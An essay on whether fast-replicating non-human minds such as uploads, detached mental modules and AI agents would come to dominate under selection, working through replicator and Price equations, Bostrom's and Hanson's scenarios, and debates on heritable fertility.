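# Evolution among replicators unlike humans, and whether they would come to dominate

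## What does it take for selection to favour one kind of mind over another?

In natural selection, the types that multiply fastest make up a growing share of a population. A small literature in evolutionary theory and long-term futures thinking covers how this would affect minds once technology allows kinds other than the human one. The candidates include uploads (working software copies of particular human brains, also called emulations or ems), mental modules detached from any whole person, artificial agents, and space probes that build copies of themselves. All of these would be replicators, meaning things that copy themselves or that others copy, and whose features affect how many copies are made. The worry is that if some of them multiply faster than we do, they will come to dominate, and whatever they lack will be mostly missing from the future.

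The idea is almost as old as Darwin's theory. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, Samuel Butler got hold of the *Origin of Species* shortly after he arrived in New Zealand, and on 13 June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper printed his pseudonymous letter *Darwin Among the Machines*. Butler proposed, with a good deal of irony, that people were building their own successors. He suggested that usefulness to humans played the role for machines that natural selection plays for animals, though machines still needed humans to reproduce. Moravec (1988) wrote in *Mind Children* that once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture can evolve without human biology. In the 1990s the economist Robin Hanson analysed the economics of uploading and then the dynamics of a race to colonise space. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew on both analyses in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004),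 which describes a scenario where competition replaces minds like ours with more efficient ones that are unconscious or joyless. Bostrom did not predict this outcome. He thought we have no strong reason to assume either that evolution leads there by default or that it doesn't.

The claim that such replicators will dominate bundles together three statements, and any one of them could be false while the other two are true:

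1. Replicators unlike us that multiply faster than we do are possible, and there is a route to them from where we are.
2. Selection acts on them. Their differences survive copying and go on affecting growth for long enough to matter.
3. Nothing stops the process: no government, treaty or technology holds the faster types back.

Human-like minds might be close to the best possible design, in which case very different minds would stay rare. Better designs might exist, but copying might be so exact that no new variants ever appear. Or variants might appear and start to spread until a law prohibits them. An argument that establishes only one of the three statements therefore still allows for a human future, and much of the disagreement in this literature comes from people defending different statements. The theory is most developed on the question of whether selection acts.

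### Three conditions, and no genes

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin boiled Darwin's scheme down to three principles in *The Units of Selection* (1970):

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour (variation).
2. The variants survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments (differential reproduction).
3. There is a correlation between parents and offspring in how much each contributes to future generations (heredity).

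The population evolves as long as all three conditions hold. Genes aren't among the conditions because the correlation between parent and offspring could come from chromosomes, from other material in the cell or from culture. Lewontin concluded that any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve.

Selection doesn't require scarcity either, which is more surprising, since Darwin got the idea of natural selection from reading Malthus on overpopulation. Lewontin's example is two bacterial strains growing in more broth than they can use. If one divides faster, its share of the population rises, even though neither takes anything from the other. So a rich future with room for everybody would not end selection.

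The environment, however, matters a great deal, because a molecule or a mind is fit only relative to the conditions it multiplies in. Lewontin described experiments in which Spiegelman and colleagues let bare RNA molecules multiply in a mixture of chemical building blocks and a copying enzyme. One mutant resisted a chemical that interferes with copying. Without the chemical, the mutant and the original both doubled every minute, so their ratio stayed the same. With it, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1, so an hour of copying would multiply the mutant's numbers, relative to the original's, by about 40,000.

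Godfrey-Smith (2007) refined this list in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, pointing out that fitness itself need not be heritable if a trait connected with it is. If tall individuals have more children and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height has no effect on fertility from then on. He also showed that counting offspring can mislead. Suppose individuals of two types each split in two, one type every day and the other every second day. All of them leave the same number of offspring, but the faster type grows by a factor of 2 a day and the slower by about 1.41. This matters for software, where making a copy might take minutes.

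Godfrey-Smith also doesn't require copying to be faithful, only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble randomly chosen members of the population. Nor does it matter to the theory whether selection is natural or artificial. This answers an obvious objection to Butler, that people choose which machines to build, because their choices are the selection. Hendrycks (2023), in *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, gives the modern example of media platforms, which keep and refine the recommendation algorithms that hold users' attention and discontinue the ones that don't.

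The thing that competes can also differ from the thing that multiplies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* explains that the philosopher David Hull used "interactor" for an entity that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, so that selection acts on it directly. A firm could be the interactor, and the program it runs could be the replicator. The program would then spread because firms that run it do well, whether or not spreading is one of its goals.

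The conditions exclude some cases. Suppose an upload makes thousands of copies of itself because it happened to win a lucrative contract. The copies inherit its memories and temperament but not its luck, and they multiply no faster than anyone else's copies. The lineage (a replicator together with its copies and their copies) is large, but nothing about it will make it keep growing faster than the others.

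### How long a small advantage takes

The standard way of turning all this into arithmetic is the replicator equation. Let $P_i$ be the number of replicators of type $i$, and let $f_i$ be their growth rate, or fitness, so that

$$\frac{dP_i}{dt} = f_i P_i .$$

The share of the population that belongs to type $i$ is $p_i = P_i / \sum_j P_j$. Differentiating that share gives

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = (f_i - \bar f)\,p_i, \qquad \bar f = \sum_j p_j f_j .$$

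Under this equation, a type gains share when it grows faster than the population average $\bar f$ and loses share when it grows more slowly. Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, derives it for self-replicating entities of any kind.

Take two types, one growing at 5% a year and the other at 6%, and let the faster one start as one individual in a million. With yearly compounding, the ratio of fast to slow rises by a factor of 1.06/1.05 each year, which is a little under 1%. To reach parity that ratio has to rise a millionfold, so the time needed is

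$$t = \frac{\ln(1{,}000{,}000)}{\ln(1.06/1.05)} \approx \frac{13.82}{0.00948} \approx 1{,}460 \text{ years.}$$

| Years elapsed | Share of the faster type |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 500 | 0.011% |
| 1,000 | 1.3% |
| 1,500 | 60% |
| 2,000 | 99.4% |

For most of a millennium, an observer would see no notable change. A type's initial rarity matters rather little, because the time it takes to spread grows only with the logarithm of that rarity. Starting at one in a billion would add only about 730 years. The gap between the growth rates matters much more. Bostrom supposes that a population of uploads might double in days or less. If a type doubles every day while its rival's numbers hardly change, it grows from one in a million to half the population in about twenty days.

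In the example, growth of 5% a year for 1,460 years would multiply a population by roughly $10^{31}$, which is absurd for anything made of matter on one planet. But the result doesn't require such growth, because the growth rates affect the shares only through the difference between them. If the same amount is subtracted from both rates, so that one type barely grows and the other shrinks, the equation gives the same takeover at the same speed.

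But the difference has to last. A 1% edge that holds for fifty years and then reverses has almost no effect. Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that technology now changes so quickly that practices well suited to one level of it have no time to spread through the world before the next level arrives. If technological change eventually slows, they will have time. Very fast copying would have the same effect, because a whole takeover could then happen within a short period of stable conditions.

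The basic equation also leaves out chance. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (2025) notes that the equation is deterministic and treats the population as infinite. In a real population of a million, a variant with a frequency of one in a million is a single individual, and a fatal accident in its first week would eliminate the variant.

A type's growth rate can also depend on how common each type is. In Baez's version, each $f_i$ is a function of the numbers of every type. A type that does well only while it is rare will spread until its advantage disappears, and the two types will then coexist. Baez concludes that differences in fitness guarantee change, but not an increase in average fitness. So "faster types take over" follows from the equation only if we also assume that the faster type stays faster when it is common.

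### What copying does to the result

The replicator equation takes for granted that like produces like. A second piece of mathematics, which George Price worked out around 1970, drops that assumption. Pick any measurable trait $z$ and give each parent $i$ a relative fitness $w_i$, scaled so that the average is 1. Write $\Delta z_i$ for the difference between parent $i$ and its offspring. Then the change in the average trait from one generation to the next is

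$$\Delta \bar z = \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{E(w\,\Delta z)}_{\text{transmission}} .$$

Price's equation splits the change in a trait's average value into a selection term and a transmission term. The selection term is the covariance between fitness and the trait, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. The transmission term is the average change in the trait between parent and offspring, weighted by how many offspring each parent has. Gardner (2020) stresses in *Price's equation made clear* that the equation is an identity. It follows from the definitions alone and predicts nothing without values for its terms, but it separates two causes of change that are easy to confuse.

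To apply it to the two growing types, let $z$ be 1 for the faster type and 0 for the slower, so that the average of $z$ is the faster type's share. When the two types are equally common, the selection term is about 0.0024, a gain of roughly a quarter of a percentage point a year. If copying is perfect, the transmission term is zero and selection accounts for the whole change.

Now suppose that each year 1% of the faster type revert to the slower one because of copying errors, because they change their minds, or because somebody repairs them. The faster type then grows by a factor of 1.06 × 0.99 = 1.0494 a year, slightly less than the slower type's 1.05, so it never takes over, even though it reproduces faster.

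Changes introduced during transmission can outweigh selection. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five in the previous generation. In one run, the singers with the most intricate songs attracted the most pupils, so selection always favoured intricacy. But the pupils forgot details and filled the gaps with something more obvious, so songs became steadily simpler. The resulting curve looked almost identical to one from a run in which pupils preferred simple songs.

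Nettle built the forgetting into this toy model, so it shows only that such a thing can happen. But he gives a reason to expect it more in culture than in biology. Cells copy DNA the same way whatever it encodes, whereas people nearly always reshape what they pass on, because they are trying to do something with it. Minds able to edit themselves and their copies would presumably be more like the singers. Anyone who predicts their future from growth rates alone is assuming that the transmission term is zero.

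### Two senses of "outcompeted"

Bostrom considers competition between eudaemonic agents, his term for agents that keep consciousness and activities worth having for their own sake, and fitness-maximizers, which put everything they have into their own spread. He distinguishes two ways the eudaemonic agents could be outcompeted. The fitness-maximizers could gradually acquire the resources that the eudaemonic agents started with, and the eudaemonic agents would die out. Or the eudaemonic agents could survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but as a steadily smaller fraction of a growing total.

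The 5% and 6% types illustrate both cases. If the total can keep growing, the slower type grows every year, and after two millennia it is vastly larger than when it began, though it makes up 0.6% of the whole. If the total is fixed, the same shares mean that the slower type has lost more than 99% of its members. The replicator equation gives the same result in both cases because it tracks only shares. Which case applies depends on whether resources keep expanding and whether the slower type can keep what it owns.

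Bostrom is pessimistic about both. He notes that even settling space in all directions at the speed of light would increase resources only polynomially, while unchecked populations grow exponentially. He also doubts that eudaemonic agents could protect their property for ever from far more powerful neighbours. Even if they could, he would call the outcome a disaster, because the fitness-maximizers would have used up matter and energy that could have gone to something better.

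That last judgement depends on the baseline used for comparison. Later in the same paper, Bostrom accepts that non-eudaemonic agents, such as non-sentient robots that own property, might on balance do good while shrinking the eudaemonic share, provided they enlarge the total enough. A falling share is therefore a loss only if it leaves the eudaemonic agents with less than they would otherwise have had. For example, an agent that goes from owning half a planet to owning a thousandth of a galaxy is better off than before, but worse off than if it had received the whole galaxy.

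### A future nobody picked

Assadi calls the more general danger an "evolutionary future", in which competition between actors pushes the future in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The test is what the dominant actors would have decided beforehand if they had been able to control the direction. The term excludes compromises that leave everyone a little dissatisfied and competition that somebody set up on purpose, such as a market or an election.

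The definition also doesn't depend on whether the future is good or bad. An evolutionary future might be very good, and if people deliberately handed the world over to some new kind of mind, that would still be a chosen future, however alien the result.

Assadi's historical example is farming. Agriculture gets more food out of a given area than hunting and gathering, so farming societies could support more people, and they tended to win when growing numbers brought them into conflict with foragers over land. Over thousands of years foragers moved away, died or took up farming, until nearly everyone farmed. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and more diseased than the foragers they displaced. Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history. Assadi objects to the word "mistake" because nobody was in a position to make a decision. Stone Age people had no means of coordinating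 across a continent.

The example is a good one, but it is weaker evidence than it might appear. Assadi offers the competitive account as a plausible reading of the evidence about how farming spread, not as settled fact. That most foragers would have refused to farm is an inference from the health of early farmers, and people may care about other things, such as having more surviving children or a store of grain. The case does show selection working without genes or intent. The replicator was a way of life, and it spread because it supported more people per acre, regardless of its effect on their health.

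Farming did not stay dominant, since industry later transformed the farmers in turn. Assadi sees two ways a future evolutionary outcome could last longer. Technology might stop advancing, leaving the practices that are most competitive at that point dominant indefinitely. Or competition might change what the actors want, and a later generation that gained full control over its future would use that control to pursue the changed goals. He also says that any of three conditions could in principle prevent all this: a world government, strong multilateral coordination, or technology that makes defence much easier than attack.

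Foragers could join the winners and remain recognisably human, an option that eudaemonic agents may not have. Bostrom raises the possibility that some eudaemonic agents would survive a struggle for resources only by losing the inclinations that made them eudaemonic, or by permanently suppressing them. He thinks it far from clear that this would happen, though an ecologist might expect it when a less efficient type meets a more efficient one. His reason is that these agents, unlike plants and animals, can form strategic alliances and might bargain for a safe place on the winning side.

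## Why might human-like minds stop being the fittest design?

Human minds have so far competed only with other minds made of neurons. Nobody can copy part of a living brain, or connect it to part of another brain as densely as regions within one brain connect to each other. Bostrom argues that the human design may be the best one only under these limits. If technology lets people copy mental modules at will, link them at high bandwidth and build architectures that neurons can't support, another design may become the fittest, and there might be no niche left for human-like minds. In his two scenarios, minds either break up into parts that are bought and sold or stay whole but do nothing except work.

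### The mindless outsourcers

The first scenario proceeds by small steps, and each makes commercial sense to whoever takes it:

1. Some people upload and make many copies of themselves.
2. Neuroscience and AI advance until engineers can isolate single cognitive modules and connect them to modules from other uploads, perhaps after some training.
3. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more. This creates pressure to standardise. There might be several standards, with some modules specialising in translation between them.
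4. Uploads begin to buy what they used to do for themselves. They rent arithmetic when they need to do their accounts, then a language module to put their thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module that scans their goals and manages their assets.
5. Some uploads prefer to do their own thinking, like people who knit their own cardigans. They are less efficient, and the others gradually outcompete them.

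The survivors could be single modules, vast colonies of modules, or units about as complex as a person but with a very different architecture. Bostrom fears that none of them would be conscious, though the steps of his argument depend only on efficiency.

The second step assumes that a mind has parts that engineers could detach. Scientific American's *Evolution Did Not Snap the Brain Together like LEGOS* describes a dispute over whether the brain consists of separate evolved modules. Linking whole brains may be easier than taking them apart. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, argue that most of the cortex runs variations of one general algorithm, which adapts to whatever signals it receives. When experimenters rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of young animals to the area that normally handles hearing, it developed visual representations. Some 200 to 250 million fibres connect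 the two halves of a human brain, and cutting them appears to leave two minds in one head. Sotala and Valpola guess that merging two people would take at least millions of connections, while the implants of the time provided hundreds. Uploads could be connected in software, without surgery.

But if a brain area's function depends on the signals it received as it developed, a piece of one person's cortex is fitted to the rest of that person. So the evidence that brains could be joined is also evidence that their parts would not be readily interchangeable.

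Artificial systems might exchange parts more easily than human minds can. Beren (2023), in *Composable latent spaces BCIs modular minds*, expects AI systems to pass code and weights (the learned numbers that determine a neural network's behaviour) to one another much as bacteria pass genes. A useful module could then spread through lineages with no common ancestor. The module would be the replicator, and the minds containing it would be temporary assemblies.

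### All work and no fun

In the second scenario, minds remain whole and perhaps conscious. People enjoy humour, art, dancing, games and friendship for their own sake. Bostrom says that the tastes behind these activities were adaptive in our evolutionary past, but they may not be in future. Perhaps the fittest way of life will be constant repetitive work, aimed at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

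Suppose two uploads cost the same to run and produce the same amount per hour, but one works 16 hours in every 24 and the other works all 24. The second earns 50% more. If both spend their earnings on making copies, the second type spreads faster. Unrestricted copying could also push incomes down to the cost of running a mind, and the first type might then be unable to pay for its own hardware.

Rich people today have plenty of leisure and few children, an apparent counterexample that Bostrom explains by arguing that human nature is out of equilibrium with present conditions. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would probably donate all the sperm he could to sperm banks. Few men do, because most people have no great desire for reproductive success for its own sake. If technology and society stayed as they are, he thinks our preferences would probably evolve to fit them.

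This scenario needs much less technology than the first one. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), a review of Hanson's *The Age of Em*, Scott Alexander argues that minor adjustments to uploaded brains could remove leisure without anyone designing a new kind of mind. To begin with, companies would copy only the best workers in each field. Hanson suggests that uploads might then suppress their sexuality, because sex takes time and they don't need it to reproduce. Alexander adds that employers could apply a simulated stimulant to selected brain regions, so that workers could never drift off task, and could also control workers' reward centres directly. With both adjustments, workers might never think, or want to think, about anything except the job.

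Drifting off task may not be a waste of time. In *A Tangled Task Future*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes two key networks that are entangled with the rest of the brain. One manages attention and decisions, and the other manages mind-wandering, long-term memory retrieval and self-reflection. If good ideas depend on the second network, suppressing it would help with routine work but hurt inventive work. Selection might then remove mind-wandering from bookkeepers but not from engineers.

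Constant work also needn't be miserable. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an extract from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns against projecting our feelings onto the workers. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists some considerations he raises: selection would probably favour people who like work; some present causes of unhappiness, such as injury, would be gone; and happiness may or may not make people work harder. If happiness does make them work harder, selection could preserve it while eliminating most of the activities that now produce it.

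### Six limits on being human

Sotala, in *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012), turns these scenarios into a general claim. He thinks that many human values are adaptive only because certain limits hold, and he lists six that technology could remove:

- We don't know the best strategy for satisfying our desires, and lack the willpower to follow it.
- Our minds are distinct from one another.
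- We can't rewrite our desires.
- We can't build superintelligent AI.
- We can't outsource our thinking until no conscious experience is left.
- We can't copy the best workers.

Some of these limits could disappear gradually. For example, the ethicists Zohny and Savulescu discuss a spectrum of linked minds, from loosely connected pairs to complete mergers.

Sotala models what happens next on another of Spiegelman's RNA experiments. Spiegelman repeatedly moved viral RNA to fresh dishes that contained everything it needed to be copied. The strands no longer had to make protein coats, so shorter strands, which copied faster, took over. In Sotala's account, the strands shrank from 4,500 bases to 220. He concludes that if the range of possible minds widens, it "seems inevitable" that replicators very different from us will eventually dominate.

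Merging minds, outsourcing and copying workers could all make a lineage grow faster, but the list also includes rewriting your desires so that you are blissfully happy and do only the bare minimum to survive, which would slow the lineage's growth. People might well be tempted to do that, but selection would work against them unless their bliss depended on their output, which is the kind of bliss Alexander imagines employers providing.

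The RNA is also a poor model for an economy. It could lose most of its genes because the experimenter supplied everything those genes used to provide. Uploads would have to pay for the hardware they run on, so they would keep whatever abilities they need to earn a living. How much of a human mind that includes depends on what work is available, which the experiment doesn't show.

### What a larger set of designs implies

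Both Bostrom and Sotala reason from a wider choice of designs to a different winner. Let $H$ be the set of minds that biology allows, and let $T$ be the larger set that technology allows, which includes everything in $H$. If $f(x)$ is the fitness of design $x$ in some fixed environment, then

$$\max_{x \in T} f(x) \;\ge\; \max_{x \in H} f(x).$$

This inequality is certain, but it establishes very little. Its two sides could be equal, in which case a human mind is still among the best designs. The new winner could also be a human mind with a built-in calculator. To conclude that human-like minds would disappear, we need three more claims: that the new optimum is far from the human design, that something can reach it, and that the gain outweighs the disadvantages of switching.

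To illustrate the first claim, Sotala describes humans as occupying a narrow region in a space with many dimensions. A simplified calculation shows how easily the best design could lie outside that region, though it doesn't estimate how likely that is. Suppose that each of his six limits is a separate dimension, that human minds cover half the range of each, and that the best design is equally likely to be anywhere in the space. The chance that it falls in the human region is then $(1/2)^6$, or less than 2%. In reality, the dimensions aren't independent. For example, copying makes outsourcing more profitable. The best design also isn't equally likely to be anywhere, because fitness depends on the environment, and ours is full of tools, laws and languages that people made for human minds.

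The second claim is about how a population could reach a better design. Selection improves a design through changes that each have to increase fitness, so a population can get stuck on a local peak, where every small change makes things worse even though much better designs exist further away. Hanson makes a related assumption in *The Age of Em*, according to a review on the blog Bayesian Investor. He expects uploads to be so hard to understand that engineers could tweak them but would need a long time to re-engineer them into something very different. He also expects uploads to live through many subjective centuries before anyone builds comparable AI from scratch.

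If he is right, human-like minds would not be displaced for a long time. However, engineers, unlike blind selection, aren't confined to small profitable steps, since they can fund a project that loses money for years. And an AI built from scratch doesn't have to descend from a human mind, so a local peak would protect us from gradual transformation but not from replacement. Hanson's order of events also looks doubtful now, because nobody has uploaded a human brain, while companies already sell AI systems that can do many kinds of office work.

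As for the cost of switching, it matters a great deal whether a lineage pays once or keeps paying. Suppose that converting to a new design uses up a fraction $k$ of a lineage's resources and afterwards raises its continuous growth rate by $s$. It catches up with an otherwise identical lineage that didn't convert after a time

$$t = \frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{1}{1-k}.$$

If conversion costs a lineage half of everything it owns and adds one percentage point to its annual growth rate, catching up takes about 69 years. If it adds 100 percentage points, catching up takes about eight months. A one-off cost therefore only delays the change, provided the advantage lasts. A continuing cost reduces the growth advantage $s$ itself. A mind assembled from rented modules never catches up if it spends its whole gain on translating between them.

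### The case for keeping a mind in one piece

Bostrom accepts that minds which outsource some of their abilities might be outcompeted if modules remain hard to combine. A mathematics module might work well only with a language module tailored to it, and both might have to fit the executive module. Standardisation could then be almost unworkable, and the most efficient unit might be a bundle of abilities about the size of a human mind. But he sees no compelling reason to be confident of this.

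In a footnote, he cites the relevant economics, Ronald Coase's 1937 paper *The Nature of the Firm*. Coase asked why firms exist if people can buy everything they need on the market. His answer was that using the market has costs, such as finding a supplier and agreeing a contract, so a firm does for itself whatever would cost more to arrange outside. The same reasoning applies to a mind. Suppose an upload uses 10 units of computing on a problem that a specialist module would solve for 1. If translating the question and checking the answer takes 3 units, outsourcing saves 6. If it takes 12, outsourcing uses 13 units in total, so the upload should do its own thinking even though the specialist is ten times as efficient.

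Hanson's account of tangled tasks suggests which mental tasks would be outsourced and which would not. Two tasks are tangled when doing one requires detailed coordination with the other. Coordination is easier inside one head than between people, and automation has generally started with the least tangled tasks. Planning, negotiating and making decisions are among the most tangled. Arithmetic should therefore be easy to outsource, while the executive module, the last to go in Bostrom's scenario, should be the hardest. Outsourcing might stop at a human core that buys many services, of which a person with a calculator is already a simple example.

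Hanson argues that human minds have two further advantages. Evolution has integrated their wide range of mental tools far better than programmers have integrated almost any software. A great many other things have also adapted to human minds, which helps them persist, just as old software often survives because too much else depends on it. He thinks something recognisably like us might be most competitive in the very long run, but he doesn't claim to know what will be.

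The argument from integration, though, supports bundles but not necessarily human ones. Suppose someone trains a mathematics module from one person and a language module from another until they work well together. That could be very expensive, but the pair can then be copied as a unit, spreading the cost over a million copies. Copying therefore makes it worthwhile to tailor parts to each other in combinations evolution never tried. The result could be as tightly integrated as a human mind but nothing like one. The argument from the installed base is more specific to humans, but it weakens as more of the world adapts to other kinds of mind.

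Hanson himself doubts that a worker would need a whole human mind. In *General Evolvable Brains*, another post on Overcoming Bias, he guesses that for many jobs one could discard 50% to 90% of an upload's modules before performance suffered too much. He reasons that evolution searches more easily when it has spare parts. In a toy problem he cites, circuits of logic gates connect four inputs to four outputs. Four gates are enough for every possible mapping, but random changes find new mappings easily only with about sixteen. The brain may likewise have far more tools than any single task requires.

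A stripped-down upload would be cheaper to run but worse at adapting when the job changed. Stripped-down versions should therefore outcompete whole minds in stable work, while whole minds would keep some advantage in work that keeps changing. Even there, a firm could store one whole mind and make specialists by stripping down copies of it as needed. If firms did this, human-like minds would survive as master copies but make up very little of the working population.

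### Would play survive as a signal?

The lag in human preferences can't explain all our unproductive habits. As Bostrom notes, our Pleistocene ancestors already had many of them, and other animals also make extravagant displays. One explanation is costly signalling. Only a fit peacock can grow and carry an enormous tail, so the tail is reliable evidence of fitness, and peahens evolved to prefer it. A joke or a dance might similarly demonstrate mental or physical quality. Future minds will presumably still need to impress each other, so perhaps play and art will survive, and perhaps even consciousness.

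Bostrom can't rule this out, but he has three replies. One is that many displays in nature serve sexual selection, whereas uploads and similar minds may reproduce asexually. This is only a partial answer, because he also says that displays advertise status, allies and willingness to fight, all of which asexual minds could still care about.

His point about auditing is stronger. Professional lenders check a borrower's bank statements rather than whether he wears a Rolex. If an auditor could inspect a mind directly and certify its abilities, an honest signal would still be hard to fake but would take much less effort to send. Minds that spent years on poetry to signal their abilities would be at a disadvantage. Inspection may not reveal some qualities, such as how a mind will behave in a situation it has never met. Even then, an employer might learn more by giving a copy of the applicant a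 day's trial than by judging the applicant's sense of humour.

Lastly, the displays that survive might be worthless. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed at potlatch ceremonies by publicly destroying wealth. Like music, this is a costly signal, but few people would want to fill the future with it. If costly signalling persists, it gives minds a reason to waste resources, and whether they waste them on anything we value is a matter of luck.

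### The record of progress

Bostrom makes two objections to a more general source of optimism, which he calls the Panglossian view. Life began with simple unconscious organisms and has produced language, science and rising living standards, and on this view it is reasonable to expect more of the same.

One is that the record may be due to luck. Suppose that on 99.9% of the planets where life starts, it dies out before producing anyone who can think about the matter. The inhabitants of the other 0.1% would look back on billions of years of success. If life succeeded on every planet, its inhabitants would see the same thing. Let $E$ be the observation that life on our own planet got as far as intelligent observers. Provided there are enough planets for observers to appear somewhere in either case,

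$$P(E \mid \text{observers, success is rare}) = P(E \mid \text{observers, success is common}) = 1,$$

so the observation gives no reason to prefer one hypothesis to the other. Bostrom calls this an observation selection effect: the evidence has passed through a filter, because there is nobody to observe the failures.

The filter covers only what had to happen for observers to exist. People in 1700 could already wonder about the history of life, so our existence as observers doesn't explain the progress since then. Bostrom also allows that a much closer study of evolutionary history might get around the filter.

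His other objection is that the conditions behind a good trend can end, even if the rise of intelligent life was nearly inevitable. This applies to recent progress as well. Incomes rose over the past two centuries because economies grew faster than populations, which in his view depended on people reproducing slowly and not wanting as many children as possible. Minds that can be copied in an instant need not have either trait.

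None of this is evidence that things will get worse, and Bostrom doesn't predict that they will. Sotala takes two of his six limits directly from Bostrom's scenarios, but he expects every attempt to control the process to fail and humanity eventually to vanish.

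## What happens when minds can be copied at will?

Raising and training a human worker takes about two decades. A copy of an upload has all the original's skills from the moment it starts running and costs only as much as its hardware. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) worked out how this would affect wages.

His example is an upload who practises contract law and doesn't care whether the world contains more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy. It would start without her savings, spouse or job, but it could earn a lawyer's wage, so she agrees if she thinks its life would be worth living. If wages are high enough, she doesn't need the offer, because the copy can borrow the money for its hardware and repay it from its earnings. Each copy adds competition and lowers the wage slightly. She stops making copies when the wage falls to the lowest income she would accept for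 one.

Even if most lawyers refuse to copy themselves on these terms, a few who accept can drive down wages for everyone, as long as those few can't agree to keep wages up and nobody forcibly stops them. The wage for contract law then falls to roughly the lowest that any of them will accept, and copies of the person who accepts it make up a large fraction of all contract lawyers.

This is Thomas Malthus's argument about population and food, with hardware in place of food. Let $c$ be the yearly cost of running a copy, and let $w(N)$ be the yearly wage when there are $N$ workers. If some uploads will accept bare subsistence, copying pays whenever $w(N) > c$. Since $w$ falls as $N$ rises, copying stops at the number $N^*$ for which

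$$w(N^*) = c .$$

Suppose the wage is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of workers, and starts at 100 times the cost of running a copy. Copying continues until the wage falls to that cost, at which point there are 10,000 times as many workers. Each earns a hundredth of the old wage, although total wages are 100 times what they were. If cheaper hardware later halves the cost of running a copy, the workforce quadruples and the wage halves too, so the cheaper hardware supports more minds without making each one richer.

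In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson expects that once 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful tweaks to the scanned minds, almost all wages will be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting hardware and supporting utilities.

Economic growth could postpone this but not prevent it, even if civilisation expands in all directions at the speed of light. The volume it occupies grows with the cube of time, so it increases eightfold between years 100 and 200. A population that doubles every year grows by a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, over the same century. Even a slowly reproducing population eventually outgrows the available volume if its growth rate is positive and constant, because the volume's growth rate is $3/t$, which falls from 3% a year in year 100 to 0.3% a year in year 1,000.

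### Malthus and falling birth rates

Malthus's model has been wrong about humans for two hundred years. Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, writes on Econlib that it has been a "colossal failure" for biological humans, but he thinks it applies once we can copy minds like software.

Bostrom argues that this is partly because human preferences are out of equilibrium with present conditions. If so, groups that want large families should be gaining ground. His example is the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control and sees high fertility as a divine blessing. A 1953 study found that they averaged nine children per woman. Bostrom thinks the rest of us might come to resemble them through a direct desire for descendants, an instinctive aversion to contraception or, faster than either, a culture that promotes large families. Assadi adds that income per person can't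 rise forever if a fixed stock of resources can yield only limited wealth. Population could then catch up, and the modern era would have been a brief interlude between two Malthusian periods.

Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, put numbers on this idea. United Nations forecasts assume that fertility in countries with low birth rates settles around a constant level. Collins and Page assumed instead that children partly inherit their parents' tendency to have large or small families. Their model uses the breeder's equation,

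$$R = h^2 S,$$

where $S$ is the selection differential (how far the parents of the average child differ from the average adult), $h^2$ is heritability and $R$ is the change in the next generation. For example, suppose half of all couples have one child and half have three. The average is two, but three quarters of the children come from the large families, so the average child grows up in a family of 2.5, and $S$ is 0.5. If $h^2$ is 0.3, the next generation will average 2.15 children.

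Hanson reports their results in *How Long Will Population Fall?*, a post on Overcoming Bias. With a heritability of 0.3, world fertility starts to rise again around 2060 and reaches 2.21 children per woman by 2100, compared with 1.82 without heritability. Replacement takes about 2.1, so the population would grow at the first rate and shrink at the second. In *Will evolution undo the demographic transition?*, a reviewer at the Institute for Family Studies found the idea highly plausible but warned that the paper made many strong assumptions.

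Arenberg et al. (2022) replied in *Heritable fertility is not sufficient for positive long-term population growth* with two objections. Fertility is falling even in the groups where it is highest, and in some of them it is already below replacement. Also, children don't reliably stay in their parents' group and have as many children as their parents did. If couples in a group have $n$ surviving children on average, and a fraction $r$ of those children stay and have families of the same size, each generation is $rn/2$ times as large as the last. With three children per couple and 60% doing so, that is 0.9, so without converts the group shrinks despite fertility well above replacement.

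The second objection works against modest differences in fertility but barely applies to extreme ones. A group averaging nine surviving children would grow even if three quarters of them left. The growth of such groups therefore depends mainly on whether they go on having nine, which a figure from 1953 can't show. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, who apparently co-wrote the heritability paper, accepted that whether fertility will rebound above replacement is a fair question that needs more research. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) includes a return to replacement level only as one scenario alongside continued low fertility.

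Hanson's own recent explanation for low fertility is cultural, and *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* sets out his reasoning. Selection between cultures used to eliminate harmful customs, but over the past couple of centuries the number of separate cultures has fallen sharply, and famine and war have declined. Customs still change, but with little selection to keep them adaptive, and low fertility is one result. He expects world population and the economy to decline for several centuries and innovation to stop, until insular, fertile groups like the Amish replace the present culture. *I don't think the Amish are the future of America* quotes this forecast and replies that it is no mystery how such groups stay fertile, since they keep women at home and poorly educated.

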